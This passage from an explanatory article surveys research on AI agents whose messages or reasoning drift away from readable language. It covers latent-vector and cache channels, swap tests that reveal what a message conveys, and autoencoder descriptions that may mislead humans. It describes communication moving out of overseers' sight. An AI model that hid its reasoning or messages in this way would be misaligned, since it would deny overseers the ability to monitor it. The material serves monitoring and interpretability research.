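Models can drift from ordinary wording even if nobody asks them to. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) studied the reasoning models write before answering, rather than messages between agents. In one of their examples, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" means "Only owners can merge". Training that rewards only correct final answers doesn't constrain the wording of the reasoning, and they proved that the wording can then drift without limit. Training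 a model to imitate a fixed set of examples limits the drift. In experiments, drift was greater under reward-based training when the task required reasoning that the original model couldn't already produce.

Separate training runs also drifted in different ways, even when they started from the same model and used the same data. Sullivan and Koller suggest that models trained on the same tasks might therefore be unable to follow each other's reasoning, much as Hanabi agents from separate runs misread each other's hints.

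They also proved that limiting drift limits the highest reward a model can reach. Their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning, so a model that reasoned in plain English but answered correctly more often than people would count as drifting. They defend this measure by arguing that if human-sounding reasoning would lead people to a wrong answer but leads the model to the right one, the reasoning must mean something different to the model. Even so, the theorem doesn't show that the reasoning has to become unreadable.

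Training agents for success at a task can also affect how they communicate with each other. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents that had learned to communicate in human language drifted away from it during such training.

### Messages that are not text

Some systems communicate without words. A language model represents text internally as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and one model can pass these directly to another. The system in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) transmits the vectors that a model computes just before choosing each word. Other systems pass on the cache, the model's stored record of the text it has processed. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that this lets agents exchange more information, but bystanders can no longer read it.

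Researchers can still test whether the content of such a message matters by swapping it for another. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) gave a sender four made-up facts and asked the receiver a question that could be answered only from those facts. When the receiver was given the sender's cache, it was right 100% of the time. When it was given a cache from irrelevant facts, it was right 23% to 25% of the time, about the same as guessing among four options. When it was given a cache from another question, about 64% of its answers matched the answer to that question.

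On standard math, science and medical questions, which the receiver could attempt alone, swapping in a cache from another question changed accuracy by less than 2.8 points in the main family of models. On the medical questions, blanking the cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but using one from another question lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver needed a normal-looking cache but not the information in it. An observer who only tested blanking the cache would have concluded that the agents were using it to share information about the question.

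Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, ran similar tests on models that write by repeatedly revising a whole answer. They trained two agents to exchange short vector messages, then gave each agent one of the two facts needed to answer a science question with eight options.

| Message to the receiver | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 72.6% |
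| The right message | 80.8% |
| A message from another question | 46.8% |

The wrong message did more harm than no message, so the receiver was using the content. In a simpler task, every time the researchers changed one fact the sender held, the receiver's answer changed to match. Researchers can therefore use swaps to identify what a message conveys without translating it, but only if they already have an idea of which fact to change.

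Researchers have built tools that turn vectors into text. In a natural language autoencoder, one model writes a short English description of a vector and a second model tries to rebuild the vector from the description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studies these tools as a case of emergent communication. The comparison suggests that a description could work for the second model while misleading a human reader, because training rewards the two models for accurate reconstruction. The descriptions can also include unsupported claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) slowed the growth of such claims by training the describing model to capture the whole range of vectors that would fit its description, not just a single one.

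Developers may lose little by having agents communicate in text. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites a controlled study in which an internal channel matched text but never outperformed it, though other researchers report gains on reasoning tests.

### What to record besides the messages

How much the guard can learn about Iris depends on what else the guard records. Each row of this table adds one kind of record to those above it.

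| Record | What the guard can work out |
|---|---|
| The signals | There are two, and they are equally common |
| The actual faults | One signal covers machines 1 and 3, the other 2 and 4 |
| The machine Iris goes to | She can tell 1 from 3 and 2 from 4 |
| What she could hear and see | She goes by the floor the noise comes from |
| What she does if someone swaps the signal | She relies on the signal and not on another clue |

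The last test is to swap the signal when machine 1 fails. Iris should then go to machine 2. If she still goes to machine 1, she has another way of knowing which machine has failed.

For AI agents, the equivalent records include everything each agent was given. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) treats the sender's context, the receiver's context and the message as separate, so that researchers can replace the message without changing either context. An agent's memory should also count as part of its context. In the game where copies of gpt-5.4-mini invented a code, some senders gave a message a new meaning while the receiver still remembered the old one, so an interpreter would have needed both agents' notes from that moment.

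The order of messages also matters. In one task from Gazzaev and colleagues, the first agent knew which table entry it needed, and the second had the table. With messages in both directions, the first agent was always right. With a single exchange at the end, it was right only 11% of the time, because the second agent didn't know which entry to look up. The first agent's request contained no part of the answer, so an interpreter looking only for the answer might have dismissed an essential message.

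Another approach is to check the agents' vocabulary before relying on it. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) describes a procedure that shows agents the same events, tests whether they apply a term the same way, and limits their reasoning to terms that pass. It also retests terms in case their meanings drift. The procedure reduced disagreement by 72% to 96% in simulations and by 51% with fine-tuned language models. It could catch the opposite interpretations in the light-and-switch game only if both agents could see the same lights and switches, which the separate rooms prevented.
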